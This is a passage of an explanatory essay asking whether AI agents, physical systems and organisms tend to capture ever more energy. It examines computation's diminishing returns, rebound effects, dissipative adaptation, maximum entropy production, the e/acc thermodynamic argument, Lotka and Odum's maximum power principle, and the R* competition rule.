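This supports the usefulness claim in a limited form. Agents need some energy and matter, and having more lets them compute more, but they won't necessarily want to. If an agent's goal takes 10²⁶ four-bit operations to achieve, the Vera Rubin site could perform them in about 20 hours, and the agent might have no use for the site afterwards. Agents with satiable goals may stop early, and other agents still need a reason to prefer more computation to whatever they would give up for it.

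In language models, the benefits of more computation can shrink quickly. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls roughly as a power of the computation used in training. If loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 11%. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress can continue despite these diminishing returns, provided that developers keep getting more computation out of the same physical resources.

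Test scores can flatten as well. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fitted a curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and found that among the largest models a tenfold increase in computation adds only one or two percentage points. But scores can't go above 100%, and a model near that limit can still be improving at harder work that the exam doesn't include.

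This matters for the prediction in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) that diminishing returns will eventually leave companies with huge computing budgets little better off than those with small ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares rich and poor developers' models by their chance of completing tasks of a fixed length and by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would take.

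The gap between two models can shrink by one of these measures and grow by another. Suppose two models have time horizons of four hours and one hour, and both horizons then increase a hundredfold. Both models now almost always succeed at four-minute tasks, so the gap in their success rates on those tasks has nearly closed, but the gap between their time horizons has grown from 3 hours to 300. An agent that only answers short questions would therefore gain little from the richer developer's hardware, while one that manages year-long projects might gain a great deal.

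### Efficiency against expansion

An agent can get more computation by acquiring resources or by using the ones it has more efficiently. Omohundro expected agents to do both and to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count. Greater efficiency could leave more energy for everyone else, but an agent could also use the energy it saves to do more work. If the Vera Rubin site became 340 times as efficient, it could do its present work on about 300 kilowatts, or 340 times as much work on the same 100 megawatts.

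The stopping rule shows when an agent would save energy. Suppose the agent gives up a fixed amount of utility for each unit of energy, and its computers become twice as efficient. If it did no extra computing, it would use half as much energy. The rebound effect is the share of this saving that extra computing cancels. At 100% the agent uses as much energy as before, and above 100% it uses more. In the table, *R* is the amount of computation. The first row starts from a computer that does one unit of computation per unit of energy, and each unit of energy used lowers utility by 0.01.

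| Utility from computation | Change in computation | Change in energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−*R*) | +15% | −42% | 15% |
| ln *R* | +100% | None | 100% |
| √*R* | +300% | +100% | 300% |

All three agents gain less from each extra unit of computation than from the one before, but only the agent with the satiable goal saves energy. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to make an efficient agent save energy.

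The economist William Stanley Jevons described the extreme case in 1865, when better steam engines made coal worth using for so many purposes that total consumption rose. Whole economies don't generally seem to behave this way. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation with a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, and an estimate of 87% for Spain. At these rates, greater efficiency still saves some energy.

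Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centres grew by 550%, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, attribute this stability to greater efficiency and to demand that eventually levelled off, because people can watch only a limited amount of video. They argue that demand for computation has no such limit for AI models that reason through problems, because more computation keeps improving their answers.

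Recent figures fit this argument. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. People have moved on to tasks such as making videos and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that hardware efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, but demand for computation has grown faster.

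However, these trends don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency. AI also became more capable and attracted huge investments, so its energy use might have grown even faster with less efficient chips. A better test is how strongly customers respond to prices. If prices fall in step with the energy used per computation, total energy use rises only when a 1% price cut increases demand by more than 1%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a short-run response just above this threshold and saw limited scope for the effect Jevons described. If the response were 1.1%, doubling efficiency would raise energy use by only about 7%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded weakly to price, though some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption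 rose. Short-run figures probably understate the eventual response, because people need time to find uses for cheaper computation.

Prices also depend on more than electricity. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a leading chip in 2023 cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Halving its energy use would have lowered the combined cost by less than 5%, which gives customers little reason to buy more computation. The rebound is much larger where the power supply limits how much computing can be done. A company that can get only 100 megawatts from the grid will probably use more efficient chips to do more work with the same power, which is a rebound of 100%.

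Companies made these choices, and they can usually earn more by selling more computation. Their behaviour is evidence about organisations with open-ended goals, but an AI system with a modest goal might use less energy when its hardware improves. Wiesner and colleagues recommend limits that don't depend on such restraint, including caps on the energy available to data centres. They also suggest training models with a penalty for using energy. A cap limits total consumption however large the rebound is, but a training penalty works only if the model keeps saving energy when people use it.

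## Whether thermodynamics drives systems to capture energy

Agents need free energy to think and act, but this alone doesn't make them likely to gather more of it. Some physicists have proposed that matter receiving energy from outside tends to organise spontaneously in ways that make it absorb and dissipate more. Dissipating energy means turning free energy into heat that can no longer do work, which raises entropy, a measure of disorder. If this tendency were general, machines would be likely to capture more and more energy whatever their goals, and we could predict this without knowing how they reason or whether they compete.

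### Order that depends on a flow of energy

If you gently heat a thin layer of oil from below, heat passes upwards through motionless liquid. If you heat it beyond a threshold, the oil starts to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, which carry heat faster than still oil does and disappear when the heating stops. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures. Marsh (2022) explains in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* that they appear far from equilibrium, where flows are no longer proportional to the forces behind them, and that they increase dissipation. They don't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because the surroundings gain more disorder than the pattern loses.

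Prigogine applied the same principle to living things. Corning (2002) objects in *Thermoeconomics* that this confuses order with functional organisation. Convection cells are orderly, but their parts serve no purpose, whereas the enzymes that break down sugar in a living cell help the organism to survive. An explanation of convection cells therefore doesn't automatically explain the enzymes.

A hurricane captures energy without pursuing it. It draws heat from warm seawater and dissipates an enormous amount of energy, but it will drift over land and die out because it has no goal to keep it at sea. Omohundro's chess robot, which has a goal, could give up some games now to get a faster processor later. According to Hall and McWhirter's *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023), the ecologist Howard Odum thought that the maximum power principle covered hurricanes and stars as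 well as organisms. Even if Odum was right, the principle would describe how much energy flows through a storm and wouldn't give the storm any reason to seek more.

### What England's inequality rules out

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), the physicist Jeremy England related the entropy that a process produces to how hard the process is to undo. Suppose a system passes from condition I, such as one bacterium in a broth, to condition II, such as two bacteria. In its general form, the inequality is:

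ΔS ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)]

Here ΔS is the average total entropy produced in the system and its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The two probabilities are for the change and its reversal, each within the same length of time. If the change has a probability of 1/2 and its reversal has a probability of one in a million, the process must produce at least ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1 units of entropy on average.

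England described the result as a precise statement of the second law. It sets a minimum amount of dissipation for changes that are hard to reverse, but it doesn't imply that a change is likely just because it would dissipate a lot. A wooden house would release a great deal of heat by burning, yet it may stand for centuries because nothing sets it alight. Lotka made the general point in 1922, in a passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, that the laws of thermodynamics rule out certain events but don't determine which of the remaining ones take place.

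England used the inequality to estimate how efficiently organisms reproduce. By this estimate, the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat for copying itself in 20 minutes. England also estimated the minimum heat for RNA and DNA if each copied itself once an hour. RNA, with a half-life of four years, would have to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy it that fast.

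The underlying physics seems sound. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's relation again from different assumptions. The dispute is about what it implies for living things. England's version for replicators says that the entropy produced per copy is at least ln(*g*/δ), where *g* is the growth rate per individual and δ is the rate at which individuals decay. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extends the argument to a population of *n* replicators:

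σ ≥ ln(*g*/δ) + ln *n*

Here σ is the entropy produced in making one replicator from its ingredients. It is a fixed, finite number, while the right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows. Kolchinsky concludes that no replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at constant rates per individual. Replicators can decay into waste products instead, but no universal law connects the rate of this separate process with the heat released in growth. The objection also weakens the comparison of RNA with DNA, because water breaks these molecules down by a different reaction from the one that joined them. England's inequality therefore doesn't show that organisms must dissipate more to grow faster or last longer.

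### Dissipative adaptation

England and two colleagues went on to ask which of several possible outcomes is most likely. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while a varying external force does work on it. The relative probability of two outcomes, II and III, is approximately:

ln [P(II)/P(III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln *P*ᵣₑᵥ + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

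Each Δ is the value for outcome II minus the value for outcome III. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements fit the outcome, and *P*ᵣₑᵥ is the probability of returning to the start. Ψ is the average heat dissipated on the way to the outcome, in units of *kT*, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between occasions. All else equal, the outcome that dissipates more heat on the way is exponentially more likely. England calls this tendency dissipative adaptation.

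Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three valleys, separated by barriers of equal height. Suppose the barriers are 10*kT* high, and an external force rapidly moves the left valley and its barrier up and down together by 5*kT*. The particle then hops left about 27 times as often as it hops right, usually when the barrier is low. Each time it lands in the lowered valley, it gives off energy supplied by the force as heat, without reproducing or competing with anything.

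Some papers support the idea. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) reports that the most self-organised state of a simple quantum system is the one reached after absorbing the most work. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) accepts that systems are more likely to follow paths that dissipate more energy and can therefore adapt without natural selection.

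However, everything else is rarely equal. Suppose the route to outcome II dissipates 30 units on average with a correction of 15, and the route to outcome III dissipates 20 with a correction of 3. If the other terms match, III is about seven times as likely as II, because 20 − 3 is larger than 30 − 15. Perunov and colleagues state that their equation doesn't predict that systems will maximize average dissipation. They also acknowledge that calculating the reversal probabilities exactly would require the rates of all the transitions the system can make, and anyone who knew those could simply simulate the system.

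The equation also concerns the route to an outcome, and a system that absorbed a lot of energy along the way may not keep absorbing as much afterwards. When a loud note shatters a wine glass, the glass absorbs energy from the sound, but the fragments hardly respond to it. Marsh describes a simulation of a toy chemical system, by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England, in which absorbing work led to lasting changes, after which the system absorbed less work. So dissipative adaptation, where it occurs, can leave a system absorbing less energy than it did at the start.

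### Maximum entropy production

The maximum entropy production principle is a broader hypothesis about systems that have settled into a steady flow. *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman, Childers and Vallino, 2016) describes it as the idea that an open system far from equilibrium organises itself to produce entropy as fast as possible.

The Earth's climate is a simple example. Suppose the tropics would be 60 degrees warmer than the poles if no heat flowed between them, and each unit of heat flow reduces the difference by 2 degrees. Entropy production is roughly proportional to the flow multiplied by the temperature difference, or *F*(60 − 2*F*). It is zero when there is no flow and at 30 units, when the temperatures are equal. It is highest at 15 units, which leaves a difference of 30 degrees. In 1975 the climate scientist Garth Paltridge used a model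 of this kind to reproduce the main features of the Earth's climate without representing the winds in detail.

One success doesn't establish a general law. Hans Ziegler derived a version of the maximum entropy production principle in 1963, and Roderick Dewar tried to ground it in information theory in 2003, but Chapman and colleagues found no widely accepted derivation. They still think the principle has great potential in ecology. Prigogine had earlier argued for a principle of *minimum* entropy production. Defenders reasonably reply that the two principles apply under different conditions, but then anyone making a prediction must first work out which conditions hold.

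The principle also depends on what the system is able to do. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, so it cannot carry much heat from its equator to its poles, however much entropy this would produce. Defenders can count the missing atmosphere as a constraint, but if they explain every failed prediction by citing another constraint, the principle becomes very hard to refute.

Gusev and Martyushev (2021), in *An Evolution Based on Various Energy Strategies*, defend the principle with a simulation. Their agents eat from a shared supply of food and divide once they have stored enough energy. Some lineages favour offspring that take in the most energy, others favour those that convert the most into useful form, and others favour those that waste the most. The rest vary at random. No strategy always won, and success, judged by numbers and variety, depended largely on how efficient the agents were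 at the start. But when offspring varied widely and food was hard to extract, the winning strategy was usually the one whose agents dissipated the most energy in total.

Gusev and Martyushev conclude that maximising dissipation is universal even though no single strategy is. Their results limit this conclusion, because the match was weaker when food was easy to extract, and lineages changed haphazardly when offspring varied little. The simulated agents reproduce, inherit traits and compete, so the simulation is evidence about selection and doesn't show that matter in general behaves this way.

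### A force towards more possible futures

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed something different in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). Their force pushes a system towards states from which it has more possible futures, whether or not these use more energy:

*F* = *T*_c ∇*S*_c

*S*_c is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over a fixed period, and it is large when many paths are open and about equally likely. ∇*S*_c points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and *T*_c sets the strength of the force. The formula resembles the one for a stretched rubber band, which pulls back because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is short, but Wissner-Gross and Freer count future paths instead of present arrangements.

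For example, a particle might sit in a row of five cells. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but it cannot pass the walls at the ends. Over two steps it has 5 possible paths from an end cell, 8 from the next cell and 9 from the middle. If all paths are equally likely, the entropies are ln 5, ln 8 and ln 9, so the force pushes the particle towards the middle. The push is stronger near the walls, where each move inwards adds more paths.

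In the simulations, a particle moved to the centre of a box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. A disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. Two discs also worked together to pull an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer had not programmed any of these tasks as a goal, and they suggested that the results pointed to a deep connection between intelligence and entropy.

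Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied in *The New Yorker* that the physics was invented and that success at toy puzzles gave little reason to expect success at real problems. Hilbert Kappen, a physicist, raised a technical objection: if time passes in discrete steps and the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, the entropy of the paths is the same from every starting point and the force is zero. (In the row of cells, the force exists only because the walls remove some of the particle's moves.)

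The objection about physics seems to rule out reading the proposal as a law of nature. Present collisions push a gas molecule around, and its possible future paths don't affect it, so it doesn't stay in the middle of its container just because more paths are open to it there. In the simulations, a computer worked out the possible futures and then applied the force. An engineer could build a machine that works this way, and it might well gather resources, for much the same reason that agents with random goals often favour positions with more options in the theorems by Turner and colleagues. But the machine would do so because of its design. Having more options also doesn't always require more energy, since the particle uses no more in the middle of the row than at the end.

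### The accelerationist argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, including in AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) presents the movement's reasoning as physics. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the computing company Extropic. The argument relies on England's work rather than on causal entropic forces.

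In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord write that dissipative adaptation implies that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted "to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as further cases of the same process. They define e/acc's aim as following the "will of the universe", by which they mean "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations".

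The equation supports the word "exponentially" only when the other terms are equal. The argument is weaker when extended to the whole universe. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the argument, points out that England's theory requires an outside source that does work on the system. The Sun is such a source for the Earth, but the universe as a whole has none that we know of.

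Even on Earth, life and dissipation are only loosely connected. If a tree dies, the sunlight that fell on its leaves warms the soil instead, and nearly all of it becomes heat either way. Mercury receives about as much total sunlight as Earth and has no life. A defender could reply that life does increase dissipation in some places, because a dark forest absorbs light that pale sand would reflect, but black paint would also absorb that light.

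If a future were better the more entropy it produced, civilisation would be a poor way to achieve a good one. The essay calculates that throwing a quantity of nutrients into a black hole left by a dead star would produce far more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them. Jezos and bayeslord would presumably answer that they want intelligence to flourish and don't value entropy for its own sake. That is a more attractive aim, but it doesn't follow from physics, and the argument for it no longer depends on the universe's supposed tendency to favour dissipation.

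A tendency in nature gives no one a reason to promote it. Infant mortality was high for most of human history, but that didn't mean doctors should have left it alone. There is also a tension in asking people to help the universe along. A falling person can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if we can choose whether to accelerate, the tendency can't be that strong. A universe that favoured energy use also wouldn't necessarily favour people. The essay notes that the most effective user of energy might be a mindless machine that makes paperclips.

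Jezos and bayeslord's better reply is that more intelligent organisations find and exploit more resources, so competition will favour them. This could be true even if dissipative adaptation were false, but it is an argument from selection, not thermodynamics. One sympathiser, in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. If so, present physics can hardly settle where life and consciousness are heading.

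Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics*, accepts much of the same trend but reaches the opposite practical conclusion. Following a 2025 paper by Charles Lineweaver, Herrmann-Pillath holds that evolution, including that of technology, tends to increase entropy production, and cites AI's growing energy demand as a recent example. But Herrmann-Pillath describes the principles of entropy production as trends that rarely run their full course, because living things and machines constantly disrupt each other. Often it is not even clear where one system ends and another begins, as with a river meadow, which has no fixed edge within which to measure its entropy production.

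Herrmann-Pillath recommends slowing the trend by choosing the available technology that produces the least entropy once we count its effects on everything around it, because the Earth receives plenty of sunlight but cannot easily get rid of material waste. This recommendation also depends on wanting the living world to last, so it doesn't follow from thermodynamics alone, and neither does the accelerationist one.

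## Whether natural selection favours organisms that take more energy

Natural selection can produce systems that capture a great deal of energy, even though thermodynamics alone doesn't. A plant whose broad leaves catch more light often leaves more seeds, and if its seedlings inherit the trait, the next generation will catch more light too. This can't happen with hurricanes, because a hurricane that draws more heat from the sea has no offspring to inherit the difference. How strongly selection favours capturing more energy depends on what an organism gives up to get it and how much of it goes into producing descendants.

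### From Boltzmann to Lotka

In an 1886 passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued that living things compete for a scarce resource, the low entropy that becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. In other words, they compete for free energy. He ruled out raw materials, because air, water and soil are abundant, and energy as such, because every warm object contains plenty of it.

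Lotka argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) that the advantage goes to organisms whose "energy-capturing devices" best direct free energy into uses that preserve the species. If living things already use all the energy within reach, a better competitor only diverts some of it from the others. For example, a tall tree that shades a short one takes its light, but the forest as a whole may catch no more than before. If some energy is still unused, an organism that can tap it increases the total that living things use, as the first plants on bare rock do. Selection preserves such organisms, so the total energy flow through living things increases.

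The flow can increase because there is more living matter or because the same amount of matter circulates faster. Lotka illustrated faster circulation with the food crops of the United States, which supplied about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories a year, enough for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the fields would feed twice as many people while holding, on average, no more plant matter than before.

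Lotka concluded that natural selection "tends to make the energy flux through the system a maximum", provided there is an unused supply of energy and of any additional matter that organisms need. When the energy supply is limited, he wrote, the advantage goes to the organism that uses its captured energy most economically.

The other condition is that the increase must be "compatible with the constraints" on the system. Lotka admitted that the meaning of this phrase remained to be established. A cactus short of water cannot use all the sunlight that falls on it, and a deer that grazes in the open all day may get eaten. If we can call any obstacle like these a constraint after the event, Lotka's principle becomes as hard to refute as the maximum entropy production principle. A fair test has to specify the constraints before anyone looks at what the organisms do.

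Lotka also distinguished selection from evolution. Selection can only preserve types that have arisen, so a tendency in selection doesn't guarantee the same tendency in evolution. Lotka thought suitable types would probably appear sooner or later, because the number of possible organisms is so large.

Like some later readers, Bettencourt makes a bolder claim. In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, an introduction to Lotka's paper, he argues that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Those laws do imply that every organism needs free energy, but not that organisms that harvest more will sustain larger populations. For example, a bird that catches twice as many insects by feeding in full view of hawks may raise fewer chicks.

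Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, reads Lotka more cautiously. Sciubba points out that Lotka consistently meant available energy, so an organism gains nothing in Lotka's sense by absorbing heat it cannot use. Sciubba also finds that Lotka's principle is equivalent to maximum entropy production only under strict extra conditions. According to Hall and McWhirter, Sciubba thinks the phrase about constraints fits the modern view of evolution as opportunism that depends on chance and surroundings. If so, the principle describes how selection responds when an opportunity arises, and doesn't imply that life as a whole tends towards the greatest possible energy use.

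### Why the fastest useful work wastes half the energy

Howard Odum wondered why photosynthesis was so inefficient. In 1955 he and the physicist Richard Pinkerton proposed that a process that wastes less energy also runs more slowly, so the most efficient organism may not do the most useful work per day. Odum later called the resulting idea the maximum power principle. It differs from Lotka's version by counting only useful energy and by explaining how a system reaches the maximum.

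Odum and Pinkerton's example was a rope over a pulley with a basket at each end. A basket of rocks goes down and pulls a basket of coal up from a mine. If the coal weighs nearly as much as the rocks, each trip lifts a lot of coal, but very slowly. If the coal weighs very little, it rises quickly, but most of the energy turns into heat when the rocks hit the ground.

Let *x* be the weight of the coal as a fraction of the weight of the rocks. Suppose that the baskets move at a speed proportional to the difference between the weights, which is 1 − *x*. The useful power is the load multiplied by the speed:

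*P* = *cx*(1 − *x*)

Here *c* is a constant. The falling rocks supply energy at a rate of *c*(1 − *x*), so the efficiency (useful power divided by power supplied) is *x*. At the ideal efficiency of 1, the baskets would balance and never move. The slope of *x*(1 − *x*) is 1 − 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 1/2, so useful power peaks at half the ideal efficiency, when the rocks weigh twice as much as the coal. At an efficiency of 10% or 90%, useful power is 36% of the maximum.

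The 50% figure is based on the baskets moving at a steady speed. If the pulley has no friction and the baskets start each trip from rest, they accelerate, and the average useful power peaks at an efficiency of about 62%. More generally, output peaks somewhere between the fastest setting and the most efficient one. Odum accepted that parts of a system that specialise in storage can be more than 50% efficient, and Odum and Pinkerton wrote that limited raw materials favour higher efficiency.

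The machine that works fastest gets less work out of each unit of fuel than a slower, more efficient one, but it can do more work in total when the two share a supply. Suppose one machine runs at 50% efficiency and another at 90%. By the formula above, the first uses fuel five times as fast. If each has its own tank of 100 units, the first does 50 units of work and the second does 90, although the second takes five times as long. If they share one tank of 100 units, the first gets 83 units of fuel and does 42 units of work, while the second gets 17 and does 15.

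### Tests of the maximum power principle

Hall, who studied Odum's ideas and later became one of their main defenders, concedes that Odum never really tested the principle and that Odum sometimes called a direct test extremely difficult, if not impossible. Hall and McWhirter describe one attempt, a study of the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico in which Nancy Harris, Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration at different elevations. Near sea level the trees photosynthesised most, but the heat also made them respire most. Higher up, clouds reduced the light. Net photosynthesis, meaning what remains after respiration, was greatest at an intermediate elevation of about 800 metres.

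Hall and McWhirter take this as evidence that the principle guides the evolution of forests. This seems like weak evidence, because the changes in light and temperature would be enough to produce a peak somewhere. The principle is also about which competitor prevails, and trees at 800 metres don't compete with trees at sea level.

Competition experiments come closer to testing it. In 2008 the ecologist John DeLong re-examined published experiments on protists, a varied group of mostly single-celled organisms, by Georgii Gause, John Vandermeer, and Jeremy Fox and Peter Morin. DeLong concluded that the maximum power principle predicted the outcomes when two species grew together. Such agreement is most informative when the prediction comes from measurements of each species on its own, because a species that has displaced another will be using most of the energy whatever the reason for its success.

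Ghedini, Loreau and Marshall (2020), in *Community efficiency during succession*, followed whole communities for longer. They tested a rival idea from the ecologist Robert MacArthur, that competition gradually minimises the energy a community wastes. Waste means unused resources plus the energy organisms lose through upkeep and death. They mixed six species of marine algae in each of 20 half-litre vessels, with fixed light, regular nutrients and no predators or newcomers, and sampled each vessel weekly from the day after set-up until week nine.

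The algae left less of the light's energy unused over time but spent more on upkeep. Total waste fell, with some fluctuations. Ghedini and colleagues conclude that the oldest communities did not have the highest energy flow, although Lotka's principle predicts that they would. This fits the first of their two runs, in which respiration peaked in weeks three and seven. In the second run, however, the final communities were on average the most productive. In both runs the communities were least productive at the start, when much of the light was still unused. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a steady climb to a maximum than against Lotka's claim that organisms will use an untapped supply of energy.

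Human history provides a longer record. Hall and McWhirter reproduce a list of power sources that runs from a man pushing a lever, at 0.05 horsepower, to a nuclear power station, at about 1.5 million. Coal, oil and uranium were vast unused supplies, so Lotka would have expected this rise. But supplies kept growing over that period, and inventors and buyers chose the machines. In the 1960s Odum thought that societies that limited their use of fossil fuels would be overtaken by those that didn't, at least while fuels were abundant. He later expected evolution to favour more efficient societies once fuels ran short.

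### Energy as a measure of fitness

The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen wanted to build energy into the definition of fitness, which biologists usually measure by counting offspring. In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), he imagined two grass seedlings, each of which spreads until it fills a field. The shoots stay joined in one field and separate in the other. The two fields hardly differ, but if we count individuals, the plant whose shoots separated has been far more successful. If we measure how much energy each plant controls, they look equally successful.

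Van Valen equated fitness with "expansive energy", which is what an organism has left for growth and reproduction after waste and upkeep. An animal that obtains 100 units of usable energy and needs 95 for upkeep has 5 left. One that obtains 60 but needs 50 has 10 left, and is fitter by this measure. Van Valen estimated that only about 2% of the energy modern humans control becomes expansive energy, and that the figure for a palm is similar. Small savings in upkeep could therefore matter as much as large gains in intake.

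On this view, organisms compete for other resources only because these help them control more energy. A desert plant, for example, has more sunlight than it can use, and it competes for water because water lets it use more of that light. The marine animal *Lingula* takes up phosphorus for its shell, but other animals make shells from other materials, so phosphorus isn't valuable to them in the way that energy is.

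Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), added that the total supply of energy is roughly constant. Light that one leaf absorbs cannot reach another, and organisms can fully burn each carbon atom in their food only once, so any energy one organism gains is lost to the others. Van Valen quoted Bertrand Russell's remark that "every living thing is a sort of imperialist", which seeks to turn its surroundings into itself and its seed. Exceptions occur where there is the unused supply Lotka described, such as when the first organisms reach a new lake or island.

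If fitness is the same thing as expansive energy, the claim that selection maximises expansive energy is nearly true by definition. The claim also doesn't imply that selection maximises the energy an organism takes in. Van Valen stressed that selection favours whatever brings in the most expansive energy on average over short periods, but that avoiding extinction matters more over long periods, and a lineage can be good at one and bad at the other.

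Fossils give some support for this conflict. *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits* compared clams, snails and their relatives that lived in the western Atlantic a few million years ago. It reports that each extra milliwatt of resting metabolic rate went with about 11% lower odds of survival. If one species had a 50% chance of surviving, a species using one milliwatt more would have had about a 47% chance. The data on snails and their relatives were too sparse to settle the question for that group alone. An earlier study by Strotz and colleagues found a similar pattern, which was strongest among species with narrow ranges, according to *Body-size evolution in gastropods across the Plio-Pleistocene extinction in the western Atlantic*. Animals with high metabolic rates also tend to be large, so their energy use may not be what caused their extinction.

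### Winning by needing less

When organisms compete for one scarce resource, the winner may be the one that can survive on the least of it. Suppose that a population lives on a nutrient at concentration *R*. A common formula for its growth rate per individual is μ*R*/(*K* + *R*), where μ is the fastest rate at which it can grow and *K* is the concentration at which it grows half that fast. Individuals die or wash away at a rate *m*. The population holds steady when growth equals loss:

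μ*R*/(*K* + *R*) = *m*

Multiplying out gives μ*R* = *mK* + *mR*, and so the concentration at which the population holds steady is:

*R*\* = *mK*/(μ − *m*)

Below *R*\* the population shrinks. Suppose that the loss rate is 0.1 and compare two species:

| Species | Fastest growth, μ | Half-speed concentration, *K* | *R*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grower | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Slow grower | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

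If they start together at a nutrient concentration of 10, the fast grower increases at a rate of 0.83 and the slow one at 0.48, before losses. The fast grower takes the lead, but both populations use up the nutrient as they grow. Once the concentration falls below 0.22, the fast grower starts to decline. The slow grower keeps increasing until the concentration reaches 0.125, and the fast grower eventually dies out. The ecologist David Tilman developed this reasoning into the *R*\* rule, under which the species with the lowest *R*\* excludes its competitors. The rule also holds in the model of *How public can public goods be?*, where one of two competing strains produces some of the resource itself.

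The slow grower wins because it leaves the least nutrient for its competitors. Suppose that water containing the nutrient at a concentration of 10 flows through the vessel and carries away whatever the organisms don't use, so that the loss rate *m* is the rate of flow. The organisms then take up *m*(10 − *R*\*) of nutrient per unit of volume per unit of time. When each species grows alone, this is 0.978 for the fast grower and 0.988 for the slow one, so the species that can live on less takes slightly more of the supply.

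Greater efficiency wouldn't change this total either. If each slow grower needed only half as much nutrient to produce an offspring, and its growth rate at each concentration stayed the same, *R*\* would not change. The population would double and use as much nutrient in total as before. Economists who study energy savings would call this a 100% rebound.

Experiments support the rule quite well. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about 75% of the tests in one survey agreed with it, and that 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of seas and lakes, strongly supported it. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* notes that most of the evidence comes from phytoplankton and a few grasslands, because such tests are hard to run on larger organisms. Murrell and Juliano (2012) extended the rule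 to insects in *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*. They raised three species of mosquito on different amounts of decaying matter, estimated how little each could live on, and found that these estimates predicted how well the species competed.

Trees may be different. *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* (Ju and DeAngelis, 2008) compares the *R*\* rule with the idea that the species with the highest energy intake wins. Its model trees divide their energy among leaves, roots and wood, and compete for light and nutrients. The strategy that put the most energy into roots had the lowest *R*\*, a different strategy had the highest energy intake, and the trees that won used neither.

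A likely reason is that trees must also avoid being shaded. Wood catches no light, but it lifts a tree's leaves above its neighbours'. If all the trees in a forest were half as tall, they could catch about the same light with much less wood, but any tree that then grew taller would gain light by shading the others. Competition for energy can therefore lead organisms to use a lot of it without capturing any more as a group.

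The *R*\* rule also assumes that the nutrient stays where it is. In *Nutrient fluxes at the landscape level and the R\* rule*, Ju and DeAngelis (2010) found that when nutrients move across a landscape, the best competitors can be plants that maximise the local concentration rather than minimise it. A plant that keeps nutrients from draining away has more to live on, although it may also keep more within reach of its neighbours.

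### Growing quickly or growing economically

Microbes face the same choice as the two machines with their fuel tanks. Yeast can break sugar down partly, by fermentation, or completely, by respiration, which uses oxygen. Fermentation is fast but produces only about two molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, from each molecule of glucose, while respiration produces around thirty. Biologists call the growth an organism gets from a given amount of food its yield.

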